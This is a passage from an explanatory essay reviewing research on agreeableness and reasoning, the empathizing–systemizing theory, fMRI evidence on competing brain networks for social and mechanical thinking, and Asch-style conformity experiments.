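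Many of these variables concern contentment and relationships, so they provide little evidence about reasoning. Wilmot and Ones found that agreeable people invest more in their work and work better in teams, but put less emphasis on results. In an interview for Walton College's *Agreeableness and Its Effect on the Workplace with Michael Wilmot*, Wilmot named career success, such as promotion, as the main area where agreeableness has little benefit or even does some harm. Promotion is a poor measure of sound thinking, since it also depends on who asks for it.

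### Are disagreeable people better truth-seekers?

A popular argument is that agreeable people avoid conclusions that would upset their friends, while people who don't mind giving offence can accept whatever the evidence supports. The zero correlation between agreeableness and intelligence does not refute this, because intelligence tests don't include questions with upsetting answers.

However, the argument conflates independence of mind with readiness to quarrel, and the two relate differently to intelligence. Anglim and colleagues found that intelligence correlated +0.25 with interest in ideas, +0.16 with openness to different values and +0.11 with unconventionality, which are all parts of openness. Its correlation with compliance, the part of agreeableness that involves backing down in a conflict, was 0.00, so quarrelsome people are on average no more intelligent than people who give way.

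Suspicion does not seem to help reasoning either. Stanek and Ones found a correlation of −0.17 between suspiciousness and general mental ability, which means highly suspicious people score about five IQ points lower on average than highly trusting ones. General mental ability correlated at +0.09 with trust and +0.01 with Machiavellianism (a cynical, manipulative approach to other people). Becoming more trusting would not necessarily improve anyone's reasoning, since able people may be better at working out whom to trust or may live in places where trust is safer.

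Disagreeable people may still be more willing to voice an unwelcome conclusion, which could easily be mistaken for a greater ability to reach one. Suppose 100 agreeable and 100 disagreeable reviewers each read one flawed paper and one sound one. In both groups, 60 reviewers notice the flaw and 20 wrongly suspect the sound paper. If the agreeable reviewers voice half of their doubts and the disagreeable ones 90%, the editor receives 30 correct objections from the agreeable group and 54 from the disagreeable group. The disagreeable reviewers then look more perceptive, even though both groups noticed the flaw equally often.

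The disagreeable reviewers also make 18 mistaken objections, compared with 10 from the agreeable group, so three-quarters of the objections are correct in both groups. An editor could discover this by checking how often each group's objections hold up, or by asking every reviewer for a private verdict. If the private verdicts were equally accurate, the agreeable group would be making fewer objections because candour conflicts with courtesy, and anonymous reviewing might remove much of the difference. The editor still has good reason to value the disagreeable reviewers, because an error that nobody mentions stays in the paper.

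Agreeable people could also lose accuracy earlier, by not looking for flaws they would hate to report. Private verdicts would show this too, if the reviewers judged papers by both friends and strangers. An agreeable reviewer who found fewer flaws only in friends' papers would be able to find the flaws but unwilling to look for them.

Forecasting tests judgement more cleanly, because we can check forecasts against what happens. Researchers often use the Brier score, where lower is better. For a single yes-or-no event, it is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the event happens, a forecast of 80% scores (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04, and a forecast of 30% scores 0.49. In the tournaments that Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and colleagues ran from 2011, the more accurate forecasters tended to be open-minded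 and do well on reasoning tests. People also forecast better in teams than alone.

Open-mindedness is not the same as disagreeableness, and teamwork may even favour agreeable people, who share information more readily. Researchers could test the popular argument directly by measuring agreeableness and scoring each person's forecasts before and after they saw their teammates' forecasts. If agreeable people were less accurate from the start, their own judgement would be at fault. If they fell behind only after seeing the other forecasts, they would probably be deferring too much.

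## Are people who are good with systems worse at understanding people?

Agreeableness has no link with intelligence, but it mostly reflects the wish to please, so this doesn't show how well analytic people understand others. The best-known theory on that subject, the empathizing–systemizing theory of Cambridge psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen, places people on two dimensions. Empathizing means identifying what someone else thinks or feels and responding with a fitting emotion, so it covers both cognitive and affective empathy. Systemizing is the drive to analyse or build rule-based systems, such as an engine, a tide table or the grammar of a language. Baron-Cohen holds that women on average score higher on empathizing and men on systemizing, and that autistic people tend to combine difficulties in empathizing with average or strong systemizing.

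He and his colleagues measure the two dimensions with questionnaires, the Empathy Quotient (EQ) and the Systemizing Quotient (SQ). One EQ statement is "I can tune into how someone else feels rapidly and intuitively", and one SQ statement is "I am fascinated by how machines work". The original version of each questionnaire has 40 scored statements. Respondents get two points for each strong answer in the relevant direction and one for each mild answer, so the maximum score is 80.

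The researchers assign a "brain type" by putting both scores on a common scale, subtracting EQ from SQ and ranking people by the difference. In the current version, the 2.5% who lean furthest towards empathizing are Extreme Type E, the next 32.5% are Type E, the middle 30% are Type B (balanced), the next 32.5% are Type S, and the 2.5% who lean furthest towards systemizing are Extreme Type S. The method involves no brain measurements, and because the cut-offs are percentiles, they would produce five types in any population.

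### An early claim of competition

*Cognitive styles sex the brain, compete neurally, and quantify deficits in autism* (Goldenfeld, Wheelwright and Baron-Cohen) suggested that empathizing and systemizing trade off because they might compete for space in the cortex or depend on some other shared biological resource, such as a hormone in the womb. The data were questionnaires from 277 people in the general population and 47 people diagnosed with Asperger syndrome or high-functioning autism. In the general population, women had higher empathizing (EQ) scores and men had higher systemizing (SQ) scores, but the two sexes had almost the same average total. The researchers took this to mean that the abilities compete. *Empathizing and systemizing in males, females and autism* (Goldenfeld, Baron-Cohen and colleagues, 2007) repeated the analysis and concluded that "the more EQ one has, the less SQ,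 and vice versa".

That conclusion does not follow from equal totals. Suppose women average 45 on the EQ and 25 on the SQ, while men average 40 and 30, so both groups total 70. Within each group, the best empathizers could still be the best systemizers without changing these averages. Researchers have to compare individuals to learn whether people with more of one tend to have less of the other, and the original paper gives no correlation between EQ and SQ.

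### Half a million questionnaires

A much larger study did report the correlation. In *Testing the Empathizing–Systemizing theory of sex differences and the Extreme Male Brain* (2018), Greenberg, Warrier and colleagues, including Baron-Cohen, analysed answers from 671,606 people, of whom 36,648 said they had an autism diagnosis. Most participants were British, and all had visited a website that the broadcaster Channel 4 set up for a documentary called "Are you autistic?". They filled in 10-item versions of the EQ and SQ, each scored out of 20, and short questionnaires about autistic traits and sensory sensitivity.

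The group averages matched the theory's predictions. Among people without an autism diagnosis, women scored 0.39 standard deviations higher than men on the EQ, and men scored 0.31 higher than women on the SQ. People working in science, technology, engineering or mathematics scored about one point lower than others on the EQ and slightly more than one point higher on the SQ, after adjustment for sex, age, education and region. The brain types were distributed as follows.

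| Brain type | Non-autistic men | Non-autistic women | Autistic men | Autistic women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme Type E | 1% | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| Type E | 24% | 40% | 13% | 22% |
| Type B | 31% | 30% | 24% | 27% |
| Type S | 40% | 26% | 51% | 42% |
| Extreme Type S | 4% | 2% | 11% | 8% |

Greenberg and colleagues also predicted that Type E would be the most common type among women and Type S among men, and they suggest that evolution favoured specialised brains. But Types E, B and S are defined so that each covers a nearly equal share of the population, with B's slightly the smallest. Any average difference between the sexes will therefore make E the largest group in one sex and S the largest in the other, whether or not brains are specialised.

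The larger study did not find the equal totals behind the claim of competition. Women's average scores add up to 16.2 points and men's to 15.6. The gap is only about a tenth of a standard deviation, but it is far too big to be chance in a sample this large.

Among the 634,955 people without an autism diagnosis, EQ and SQ had a correlation of −0.21. Greenberg and colleagues repeated the analysis with 14,354 visitors to a website about music and personality, who were recruited without any mention of autism. These visitors completed the 40-item EQ and a 25-item SQ, and the correlation was −0.015 (p = 0.07). If the two scores were unrelated, chance would produce a correlation at least this far from zero about 7% of the time. The true correlation may be slightly negative, but the sample is large enough to rule out anything near −0.21 in the population it came from.

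People who score two standard deviations above average in systemizing score higher than about 98% of the population. If scores follow bell curves and the correlation is −0.21, their average empathy score is 0.42 of a standard deviation below the general average (2 × −0.21). Their individual scores vary around that point with a standard deviation of 0.98 (the square root of 1 − 0.21²), so about one in three are still above average in empathy. If the correlation is −0.015, 49% are, so knowing that someone is an exceptional systemizer barely helps to predict their empathy.

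Greenberg and colleagues describe the EQ and SQ as "largely dissociable dimensions". That is a fair reading of both results, but it is hard to reconcile with the earlier talk of competition. They also list a small inverse correlation among the predictions that their second sample confirmed, but the sample did not confirm it.

Questionnaire length does not explain why the two samples differed. Short questionnaires contain more random error, which pulls correlations towards zero, so length alone should have made the first correlation the weaker one. Pooling men and women explains little, because the published averages imply a correlation of about −0.19 within each sex. The choice of items may have mattered. The documentary's title may have mattered too, because it probably attracted people who wondered whether they were autistic; more than 5% of participants reported a diagnosis, compared with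 about 1% of the population. But if a tenth of the supposedly non-autistic group had been undiagnosed autistic people with scores typical of autistic people, the correlation would have shifted by only about 0.02.

A third large sample showed a positive correlation. In *Measuring Empathizing and Systemizing with a Large US Sample*, Wright and Skagerberg (2012) gave both questionnaires to 5,186 American adults from a commercial survey panel and found a correlation of +0.22. The sex differences were similar to those in Britain, so the correlation within each sex must have been higher, at around +0.3. Wright and Skagerberg think that sampling differences probably explain why earlier Cambridge work found a weak negative correlation instead. Some people may also have flattered themselves on both questionnaires, which would have raised the correlation. If the two abilities competed for shared resources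 in the brain, the direction of the correlation should not depend on how participants were recruited, although differences between people in total resources could mask a trade-off.

### Objections to the questionnaires

Critics of the theory object that the EQ and SQ record how people see themselves. They also object to classifying people by the difference between the two scores. Wright and Skagerberg found that 17% of the people classified as Type S in their data had below-average SQ scores, and counted as systemizers because their EQ scores were even lower. The method also classifies people as "balanced" whether they score high on both questionnaires or low on both.

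Greenberg and colleagues defend the difference score on the grounds that it accounted for 19 times as much of the variance in autistic traits as sex and other demographic variables did. However, the separate EQ and SQ scores did slightly better. A model with the difference score, sensory sensitivity and the demographic variables accounted for 44.5% of the variance, and replacing the difference score with the two separate scores raised this to 45.9%. In the second model, a point on the EQ had nearly twice the weight of a point on the SQ, while a difference score weights them equally. The link between the difference score and autistic traits is also partly circular, since questionnaires about autistic traits cover some of the same social difficulties as the EQ. SQ scores rose with autistic traits in the British sample (+0.41) but fell slightly in the American one (−0.11).

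Another objection is that each questionnaire combines different traits into one score. Goldenfeld and colleagues' 2007 analysis lists three components of empathy that the EQ combines. An item about judging whether something is rude measures cognitive empathy, one about getting upset by suffering on the news measures catching other people's emotions, and one about enjoying caring for others measures sympathy. The SQ also mixes statements about machines with statements about remembering exact dates, so a man might score high because he likes technology and an autistic woman because she notices details. If so, the same score would reflect different traits, and the theory would be wrong to place sex differences and autism on a single scale.

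Baron-Cohen's group has answered some of these criticisms. Greenberg and colleagues accept that self-report and overlap between the questionnaires are limitations, but argue that the study's size and independent replication offset them. They also cite research linking the scores to genes and prenatal testosterone, which would be surprising if the questionnaires measured only self-image. They reply to the charge of "neurosexism" that the theory concerns group averages, and that prejudging an applicant for a technical job by sex would be morally and scientifically wrong. About a quarter of non-autistic men in the table are Type E or Extreme Type E, which supports this reply. Their argument from sample size is weaker, because a huge sample reduces chance error but doesn't correct for people misjudging themselves.

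### Tests with right answers

Ability tests avoid that problem. The Reading the Mind in the Eyes test, which Baron-Cohen's group also developed, shows 36 photographs of people's eyes and asks which of four words best describes what each person is thinking or feeling. In 2001, its developers found no significant correlation between scores and intelligence, and suggested that the two were independent. *Eyes and IQ* (Baker, Peterson and colleagues, 2014) pooled 77 correlations from 3,583 people and found an average of +0.24. People one standard deviation above average on the Eyes test would therefore score, on average, about seven IQ points higher than people one standard deviation below. Selective publication is a less likely explanation for this result because Baker and colleagues wrote to researchers and obtained unpublished correlations from 29 more studies.

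*Measuring Individual Differences in Measures of Autism Spectrum Disorders* reports results from 431 students at a public university in Texas who all took the questionnaires, the Eyes test and an intelligence test. Intelligence correlated at +0.27 with both the Eyes test and the SQ, but at −0.15 with the EQ. More intelligent students therefore appear better at understanding people when measured by the Eyes test, but slightly worse when measured by the EQ. The EQ and SQ correlated at +0.05, which was not statistically significant.

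Like other empathy questionnaires, the EQ predicts performance poorly. Its correlation with the Eyes test in this sample was −0.003, so poorer performance at reading faces doesn't explain why the abler students rated themselves lower on empathy. Perhaps they judged themselves more strictly. They may also have judged their empathy against their other skills. A physics student who is good with people but brilliant at physics may well describe herself as "not a people person". The study raises the possibility that people with lower general ability compensate by cultivating empathy. But if that had made them more skilled, we would expect them to have done better on the Eyes test, and they did worse.

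The positive correlation for the tests should also be discounted somewhat, because shared demands such as following instructions probably produce part of it. Vocabulary may contribute too, since the answer options in the Eyes test include some fairly unusual words. *Sty in the Mind's Eye*, a meta-analysis of 61 studies, found that the Eyes test correlated almost as strongly with vocabulary (0.25) as with other theory-of-mind tests (0.29). But vocabulary cannot be the whole explanation, because Baker and colleagues found that non-verbal intelligence was as closely related to the Eyes test as verbal intelligence was.

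Research on emotional intelligence shows the same split between tests and questionnaires. Joseph and Newman (2015) explain in *Emotional Intelligence* that psychologists use the term in two ways. Ability emotional intelligence is skill at perceiving, understanding and regulating emotions, which researchers usually measure with problems that have correct answers. Mixed emotional intelligence combines personality traits, skills and self-assessments. Women score about half a standard deviation higher than men on ability tests, but the sexes barely differ when they rate their own emotional intelligence. In *QEPro*, a study of an ability test for French managers, scores correlated between −0.07 and +0.06 with self-reported emotional intelligence, and between +0.14 and +0.28 with a test of abstract reasoning. Another ability test has shown a correlation as high as +0.60 with a reasoning test. The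 link tends to be stronger for understanding what causes an emotion than for recognising one in a face, which makes sense, because working out why a colleague feels slighted takes more inference than seeing that she does.

*Are People-Centered Intelligences Psychometrically Distinct from Thing-Centered Intelligences?* (Bryan and Mayer, 2021) provides the broadest evidence. It combined 87 studies with 24,627 participants and used only social ability tests with right and wrong answers. "People-centered" tests covered emotions, personality and social situations, while "thing-centered" tests covered numbers, space and abstract patterns. The average correlation between the two kinds was +0.29, after correction for random error in the tests. The next table repeats the earlier calculation for each large dataset. Its last column shows how many of the people who are two standard deviations above average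 with systems or things would also be above average with people.

| Measures and sample | Correlation | Above average with people |
|---|---|---|
| 10-item questionnaires, British television website | −0.21 | 33% |
| Longer questionnaires, music website | −0.015 | 49% |
| Full questionnaires, American survey panel | +0.22 | 67% |
| Ability tests, 87 studies | +0.29 | 73% |

Even in the last row, more than a quarter of outstanding analysts would be below average at understanding people. That is enough to sustain the stereotype, particularly in professions that select for analytic skill.

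Thing-centered and people-centered abilities are also fairly separate. Bryan and Mayer found that thing-centered tests correlated with one another at +0.74, so a good mathematician is much more likely to be good at spatial puzzles than at reading people. People-centered tests correlated with one another at only +0.43, and tests of social intelligence correlated with tests of emotional intelligence at only +0.23. Two-thirds of the studies used mainly students, whose scores may vary less than those of the general population. A positive correlation between the two kinds of ability doesn't rule out a trade-off in how each person divides limited practice time, but any such trade-off is too weak to make able analysts worse than average with people.

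### Autism and the two kinds of empathy

Autism is a developmental condition that involves differences in social communication, focused interests, repetitive behaviour and often unusual sensitivity to sounds, lights or textures. People sometimes cite it as proof of a trade-off between social and analytic ability. The averages in the study by Greenberg and colleagues fit this view, but individuals vary a great deal. About a third of autistic men scored higher on the EQ than the average non-autistic man, and half of autistic women had a balanced or empathizing brain type. Autistic participants were no more likely than others to work in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. The sample left out people who could not complete an online survey, so we can learn little from it about autistic people with severe intellectual disabilities.

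People with low EQ scores may still care about others. Greenberg and colleagues attribute the lower scores of autistic people mainly to difficulties with cognitive empathy, and cite experiments suggesting that affective empathy is intact. An autistic man may fail to notice that his sister is upset, then be as distressed as anyone when she tells him. People with psychopathic or antisocial personality disorder tend to show the opposite pattern, reading others well but feeling little for them. Joseph and Newman describe early evidence that understanding emotions can also help people without these disorders to treat others badly, as well as kindly.

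Because a person can have one kind of empathy without the other, a trade-off between analysis and "empathy" could mean that analytic people misread others or that they care less about them. The Eyes test and most tests of emotional intelligence measure only how well people read others, and scores on them correlate positively with intelligence. These tests don't show whether analytic people care less about others.

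Some researchers have argued that autistic people reason more rationally than others because emotion and context sway them less. In an experiment published in 2008, Benedetto De Martino and colleagues gave participants £50 and offered them a choice between a gamble and a sure option, described either as keeping £20 or as losing £30. The two descriptions are equivalent, yet people usually gamble more when the sure option is described as a loss. The wording had less effect on autistic adults than on the comparison group. In their 2021 review, *Enhanced rationality in autism spectrum disorder*, Rozenkrantz and colleagues used this and similar findings to make the general case for an advantage.

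In *Rethinking Fast and Slow in Autism* (2022), Taylor and colleagues tested the related idea that autistic people rely less on quick intuition and more on slow deliberation, and found that autistic and non-autistic adults were much alike in both. The findings can all be correct, since someone may resist a misleading description of a gamble without being a better reasoner in general.

Even if autistic people did reason better, that would not show a trade-off with social understanding, because autism could affect the two separately. A better test would compare autistic people with each other, using ability tests for both, to see whether those who had the most trouble reading others were also the hardest to mislead on the reasoning test.

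## Does the brain suppress one kind of thinking to do the other?

On tests with right answers, people who reason well tend to be slightly better than average at reading others. But they might still be unable to do both at once. Some neuroscientists compare the brain to a seesaw, in which activity in the regions for thinking about people suppresses activity in the regions for thinking about things, and vice versa.

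Most of the evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks oxygen levels in the brain's blood. When neurons in a region are more active, blood flow usually rises by more than oxygen use, so the blood there holds more oxygen and the signal goes up. Early researchers noticed that many demanding tasks lowered the signal in the same regions, mainly along the midline of the brain and towards the back of its sides. These regions became known as the default mode network, because they were most active when people lay in the scanner with nothing to do. The same tasks activate another set of regions, mostly in the upper parietal and outer frontal parts of the brain, called the task-positive network.

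The two networks are anticorrelated: when activity in one is above its usual level, activity in the other tends to be below its own, even while people rest. This relationship is measured across moments within one brain, unlike a correlation between personality and IQ, which is measured across people.

### The seesaw experiment

The anticorrelation has several possible explanations. The brain may alternate between focused work and mind-wandering, or between attending to the outside world and attending to inner thoughts. *fMRI reveals reciprocal inhibition between social and physical cognitive domains* (Jack, Dawson and colleagues, 2012) proposes a third explanation, the opposing-domains hypothesis, in which thinking about other people's minds suppresses the network for thinking about physical objects, and vice versa.

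To test it, they scanned 45 students solving problems that all required attention to the outside world. Half the problems were social and half mechanical, and each kind came as both text and video. In one social text, a girl sneaks some sweets, feels guilty and decides to put them back, and the students had to judge whether her mother knows. In one mechanical text, a snowmobile driver fires a flare straight up while moving and then brakes, and the students had to judge whether the flare will land in front of the snowmobile, which it will. The social videos showed emotional conversations between two people who often misunderstood each other, and the mechanical videos demonstrated principles of physics.

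Students had 20 seconds to read or watch each problem and seven seconds to answer yes or no. Each student did 20 problems of each of the four types in random order, with 20 rest periods in which they looked at a red cross.

The rest periods are essential because a region that is more active during social problems than during mechanical ones may be uninvolved in the mechanical ones rather than suppressed by them. Jack and colleagues therefore looked for regions where activity rose above the resting level for one kind of problem and fell below it for the other, whether the problems were presented as text or video. They found such regions in both directions. Social problems activated parts of the default mode network and deactivated parts of the task-positive network, and mechanical problems did the reverse.

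The mechanical problems were harder: participants answered about 68% of them correctly, compared with 82% of the social ones. Harder tasks tend to activate the task-positive network whatever they are about, so the researchers compared the easier half of the mechanical problems with the harder half of the social ones. The networks still differed in the same way. Difficulty also cannot explain why one kind of problem raised a network's activity above its resting level and the other lowered it, since both are harder than resting.

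In resting scans of 396 people who had never seen the problems, the most anticorrelated areas closely matched those that the problems had pushed in opposite directions, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.91. These figures compare two maps of the brain point by point, so they aren't evidence that good social thinkers reason badly.

In their main comparison, Jack and colleagues found this match without subtracting the average signal of the whole brain from their data. Researchers often take that step, but a common objection is that it can create anticorrelations artificially. For example, if two regions fluctuate independently and a researcher subtracts their average from each, the remainders will have a correlation of exactly −1. Because the pattern appears even without a task, Jack and colleagues concluded that it comes from the brain itself and that people face a physiological limit on using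 both modes at once.

### Does a weaker signal mean worse thinking?

The experiment did not test whether one mode impairs the other, because nobody had to solve a social and a mechanical problem at the same time. A direct test would compare how well people solve a physics puzzle while following a quarrel with how well they solve it while following something equally demanding that involves no people. If the quarrel impaired performance no more than the other task, the cause would be a general limit on attention.

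Jack and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had just done math problems gave less to charity after seeing a picture and story of someone in distress. This suggests that analytic thinking has a lasting effect on generosity, but people may fully understand someone's distress and still give less.

The scans suggest that social and mechanical thinking conflict only during part of a task. The opposing pattern was clear while students read or watched, but once they had to answer, the task-positive network was no longer deactivated, even for social problems. Jack and colleagues suggest that people cannot build a mental picture of a social situation and a mechanical one at the same time, but can apply either kind of thinking to a picture they have already built.

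Recent work has also raised doubts about whether deactivation, a fall in the fMRI signal, means that a brain area is less active. *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex* (Epp, Castrillón and colleagues, 2025) measured blood flow and oxygen use as well as the ordinary fMRI signal in 40 people. In about 40% of the places where the signal changed significantly during a task, oxygen use changed in the opposite direction, and this was particularly common in the default mode network. In areas that became active when people recalled their own past, mental arithmetic lowered the signal by 0.29% but raised estimated oxygen use by 1.7%. The signal fell because blood flow had not kept up with the demand for oxygen.

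Blazey, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Task-evoked deactivations*, found something similar for glucose, the brain's main fuel. They scanned 22 older adults during a simple visual task and a word-completion task. Glucose use did not fall where the fMRI signal fell, and it typically rose. Abraham Snyder co-authored both this study and the seesaw experiment.

These results don't rule out suppression, because inhibiting neurons may itself take energy. *Task-evoked metabolic demands of the posteromedial default mode network* found that the relationship between the fMRI signal and energy use depends on the task. In the rear part of the network, tasks that mainly required attention to the outside world lowered both the signal and glucose use, while a working-memory task lowered the signal but used a lot of energy. Blazey and colleagues also note that electrical recordings have shown reduced activity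 during deactivation, although results from single neurons are mixed. None of this metabolic research used social problems like those in the seesaw experiment, but it does mean that a region whose fMRI signal falls below its resting level may still be using a lot of energy.

### Other tasks, other patterns

Rest is also an awkward baseline, because people with nothing to do often think about other people. *Beyond human-likeness* found that regions for inferring mental states were no more active during a strategic game than at rest, even when the opponent was human. It suggests that participants may already have been thinking about other people at rest. Similarly, activity in the default mode network may have fallen during mechanical problems partly because students stopped thinking about other people. The rise during social problems is harder to explain this way, since the resting baseline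 already included any such thoughts.

Jackson, Humphreys and colleagues (2023) pose a more serious challenge in *A network-level test of the role of the co-activated default mode network*. A brain region can belong to different networks at different times, so they separated the fMRI signal into sets of regions whose activity rises and falls together. They used scans of 80 people watching animated shapes that either moved randomly or seemed to respond to each other's thoughts and feelings. Activity in the default mode network fell below its resting level by the same amount in both cases. They found only one network that was more active during the social animations, a frontoparietal network usually classed as task-positive. In a smaller dataset, the default mode network was no more active when people made judgements about famous people than about landmarks or animals.

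Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a difference in difficulty might explain the frontoparietal result, and that the default mode network might still matter for tasks they did not examine, such as those involving strong emotion. Jack and colleagues had already argued that artificial tasks would miss the effect, and animated triangles may not engage people the way a guilty child does.

This is a reasonable defence, but it could make the hypothesis very hard to refute. Jack and colleagues took the clean separation between the networks as evidence that their tasks were suitable. If researchers count a task as properly social only when it produces the seesaw, no result can count against the theory. They need to decide what makes a task social before they see the scans.

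Some tasks activate both networks. Jack and colleagues discuss earlier experiments in which planning or keeping social information in mind did this. In *Cooperative and Competitive Contextual Effects on Social Cognitive and Empathic Neural Responses*, solving a spatial puzzle cooperatively activated regions for inferring mental states and regions for spatial thinking, though the statistical threshold was lenient. Yamakawa, Kanai and colleagues (2009), in *Social Distance Evaluation in Human Parietal Cortex*, found that judging how well people would get on and judging physical distances used a common area. *Task-specific network interactions across key cognitive domains* found the expected anticorrelation when people had to redirect their attention, but during social thinking it found closer links between parts of the default mode network and one of the attention networks.

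Researchers have also disputed the role of the temporoparietal junction, an area above and behind the ear. Carter and Huettel (2013) describe it as active in almost all imaging studies of social thinking. But the right temporoparietal junction also responds when something unexpected draws a person's attention. If the same tissue does both jobs, at least some social thinking relies on the same mechanisms as attention.

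Studies disagree about whether the brain suppresses one kind of thinking to do the other. According to *Rethinking the role of the rTPJ in attention and social cognition*, which Jack co-wrote, one experiment found no difference in location between attention and social reasoning, another found separate peaks, and a meta-analysis found areas that overlapped but differed significantly. The paper's own analysis located social reasoning and the detection of targets in neighbouring areas. At rest, activity in one of these areas tends to rise as activity in the other falls. That fits the opposing-domains hypothesis, but the area for redirecting attention lay between the two and had connections resembling both.

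### "Social" thinking is more than one process

Part of the disagreement arises because "social" covers several kinds of thinking. In *Are strong empathizers better mentalizers?*, Kanske, Böckler and colleagues (2016) showed 178 participants videos of people describing upsetting or neutral events from their lives. After each video, participants rated their own feelings and answered a question about either the speaker's thoughts or the facts of the story. The researchers measured affective empathy by how much a participant's mood dropped after upsetting videos, and theory of mind by speed and accuracy on the questions about thoughts.

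How strongly people shared others' feelings was uncorrelated with how well they worked out what others thought, and so were the associated patterns of brain activity. Kanske and colleagues also found that, in highly emotional situations, sharing a feeling could inhibit brain activity related to theory of mind and make people worse at it. For example, a woman whose brother's girlfriend has just left him may be so upset for him that she misjudges the girlfriend's intentions. One form of social attunement can therefore interfere with another, even when people are not doing an analytic task such as a physics problem.

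"Analytic" thinking also involves more than one brain network. *Shaping the physical world to our ends* found that reasoning about tools and mechanisms, solving abstract puzzles, and inferring intentions each used a different network. The default mode network is itself only partly unified. *The Functional Convergence and Heterogeneity of Social, Episodic, and Self-Referential Thought* (Wen, Mitchell and Duncan, 2020) found broadly similar activity across tasks as varied as moral dilemmas and spatial navigation, with some differences between the network's subsystems.

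Jack's own theory allows for such distinctions. In *Mapping cognitive structure onto the landscape of philosophical debate*, Friedman and Jack limit the conflict to emotionally engaged thinking about other people's experiences on one side and physical or analytic reasoning on the other. They accept that creative thinking and detached, self-serving social reasoning use both networks. A negotiator working out a rival's next move could therefore reason analytically and infer what the rival is thinking at the same time. If this is right, the conflict has more to do with caring about people than with skill at understanding them.

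### A limit at a moment and a limit on ability

Two activities can be impossible to do at the same time without any trade-off between people's abilities in them. For example, nobody can breathe in and out at once, but people who can take in the most air can usually blow out the most too. In a press release from Case Western Reserve University, Jack compares the two modes of thinking to the drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit, but never both at once. This comparison doesn't imply a trade-off in ability either, since seeing the duck does not make anyone worse at recognising rabbits a moment later.

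Jack's advice in the release is to "cycle efficiently between" the two networks and use the right one at the right time. The students in his experiment managed this to some extent. Apart from rest periods, they had at most five seconds between problems, and they still answered most questions correctly. But they never worked through a long run of one kind of problem, so the experiment can't show how much switching hurt their performance.

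Jack, Friedman and colleagues (2016) state in *Why Do You Believe in God?* that the brain findings do not require that people who are better at one kind of thinking tend to be worse at the other, and that one person can excel at both. They suggest that the networks may suppress each other so that the two kinds of thinking don't interfere. In that case, strong suppression might help people to be good at both.

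The researchers expect individual differences to matter mainly in ambiguous situations, where people could respond in either mode. A manager planning redundancies might see a budget problem or the harm to forty families. One who sees only the budget may overlook the harm but might describe it well if asked. A manager with poor theory of mind would still do badly, so asking could help distinguish habit from lack of ability. In its press release, the university attributes some chief executives' failure to foresee public anger at their cost-cutting to suppression between the two modes, but the experiment included no executives and no such decisions.

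The 2016 paper reports a small negative correlation (r = −0.11) across six samples with 1,984 people. Those who did better on a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers rated themselves lower on concern for others. With a correlation of that size, 41% of people two standard deviations above average on the reasoning test would still rate themselves above average in concern. The concern measure was a self-rating, not a test of how well people understand others. In one of the samples, reasoning scores no longer predicted concern once Jack and colleagues controlled for religious belief and practice, the tendency to give flattering answers, and demographics.

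Being unable to use both modes at once could still affect ability over a lifetime, because people would have to divide their practice time between them. But as in the allocation model, the correlation between the two abilities across people could still be positive. To find out whether switching matters, researchers could give each person social and mechanical problems in separate blocks and then mixed together. The drop in accuracy on the mixed set would measure how much switching reduces accuracy, and the scores on the separate blocks would show whether people who are good at one kind of problem are worse at the other.

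## Does pressure to agree damage judgement in people and AI agents?

Someone who reasons well about both people and things may still abandon a correct answer when everyone else in the room gives a different one. Experiments since the 1950s have shown that group pressure can lead people to give answers they would almost never give alone. But this pressure affects some people far more than others, and yielding to it is sometimes more rational.

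### Asch's lines

Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, described experiments with groups of seven to nine male college students in a classroom. The experimenter held up one card with a single line and another with three, and the students took turns saying aloud which of the three was the same length as the single line. The wrong lines differed from it by 0.75 to 1.75 inches. All but one of the students were working for Asch, and they gave the same wrong answer in 12 of the 18 rounds. The real participant sat near the end of the row, so he heard most of their answers before giving his own.

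When people match such lines on their own, they make mistakes less than 1% of the time. Asch's 123 participants went along with the group's wrong answer 36.8% of the time. About a quarter never did, while some did nearly every time.

A single opponent had little effect, with participants making errors in 3.6% of cases. Errors rose to 13.6% with two opponents and 31.8% with three, but larger majorities had little further effect (31.2% with 15 opponents). Whether the majority was unanimous mattered more than its size. When one other person gave correct answers, participants made only a quarter as many errors. If that partner later joined the majority, participants conformed about as often as people who had never had any support. Even a dissenter whose answers were further from the truth than the majority's cut errors to 9%, although he gave participants no evidence for the correct line and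 showed them only that someone could disagree.

*Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) combined 133 experiments using Asch's task, with 4,627 participants in 17 countries. On average, participants gave the majority's wrong answer 29% of the time, or 25% in the closest replications. Conformity was higher in countries where people put more weight on the group and less on the individual. In the United States, conformity had declined since the 1950s. Participants there conformed more when the lines were closer in length, and less when the majority belonged to a group they did not identify with.

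In a more recent replication, *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) tested whether people conform merely because they gain nothing by answering correctly. They recruited 210 people at the University of Bern and placed each among five confederates. Participants who received a flat fee gave the wrong answer in 33% of the rounds where the confederates answered wrongly. For those who could earn an extra Swiss franc for each correct answer, the figure was 25%. The bonus reduced errors by about a quarter, although a larger one might have reduced them further.

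Participants also answered political questions after hearing the confederates' answers. When the confederates said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of participants said so too, but only 29% did when the confederates said unions should not. Across five such questions, the average difference was 38 percentage points. As Franzen and Mader point out, many participants may never have thought much about these questions, so people with firm convictions might be harder to influence.

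Franzen and Mader found no significant link between conformity and agreeableness, and only a small link, among women, with need for approval. If people conformed mainly to please others, we would expect agreeable people and those with a strong need for approval to conform most. Intelligence and self-esteem did not significantly predict conformity either. Openness was the only Big Five trait that did, and more open people conformed less. However, the questionnaire had just two questions per trait, and a study of about 200 people would miss a true correlation of 0.10 roughly 70% of the time. In an earlier experiment they discuss, with 102 female students, agreeable people conformed more when they had to say publicly how funny some unfunny cartoons were. Agreeableness may matter more for questions of taste, where going along with others doesn't make an answer less accurate.

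### Two reasons to conform

In 1955, Deutsch and Gerard, in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, distinguished two kinds of influence that earlier researchers had tended to treat as one. Normative influence is pressure to meet other people's expectations, and someone who yields to it may say things they don't believe. Informational influence leads people to accept others' judgements as evidence about the world. A chess player who sees a strong rival avoid an opening may conclude that it is bad, without wanting the rival's approval.

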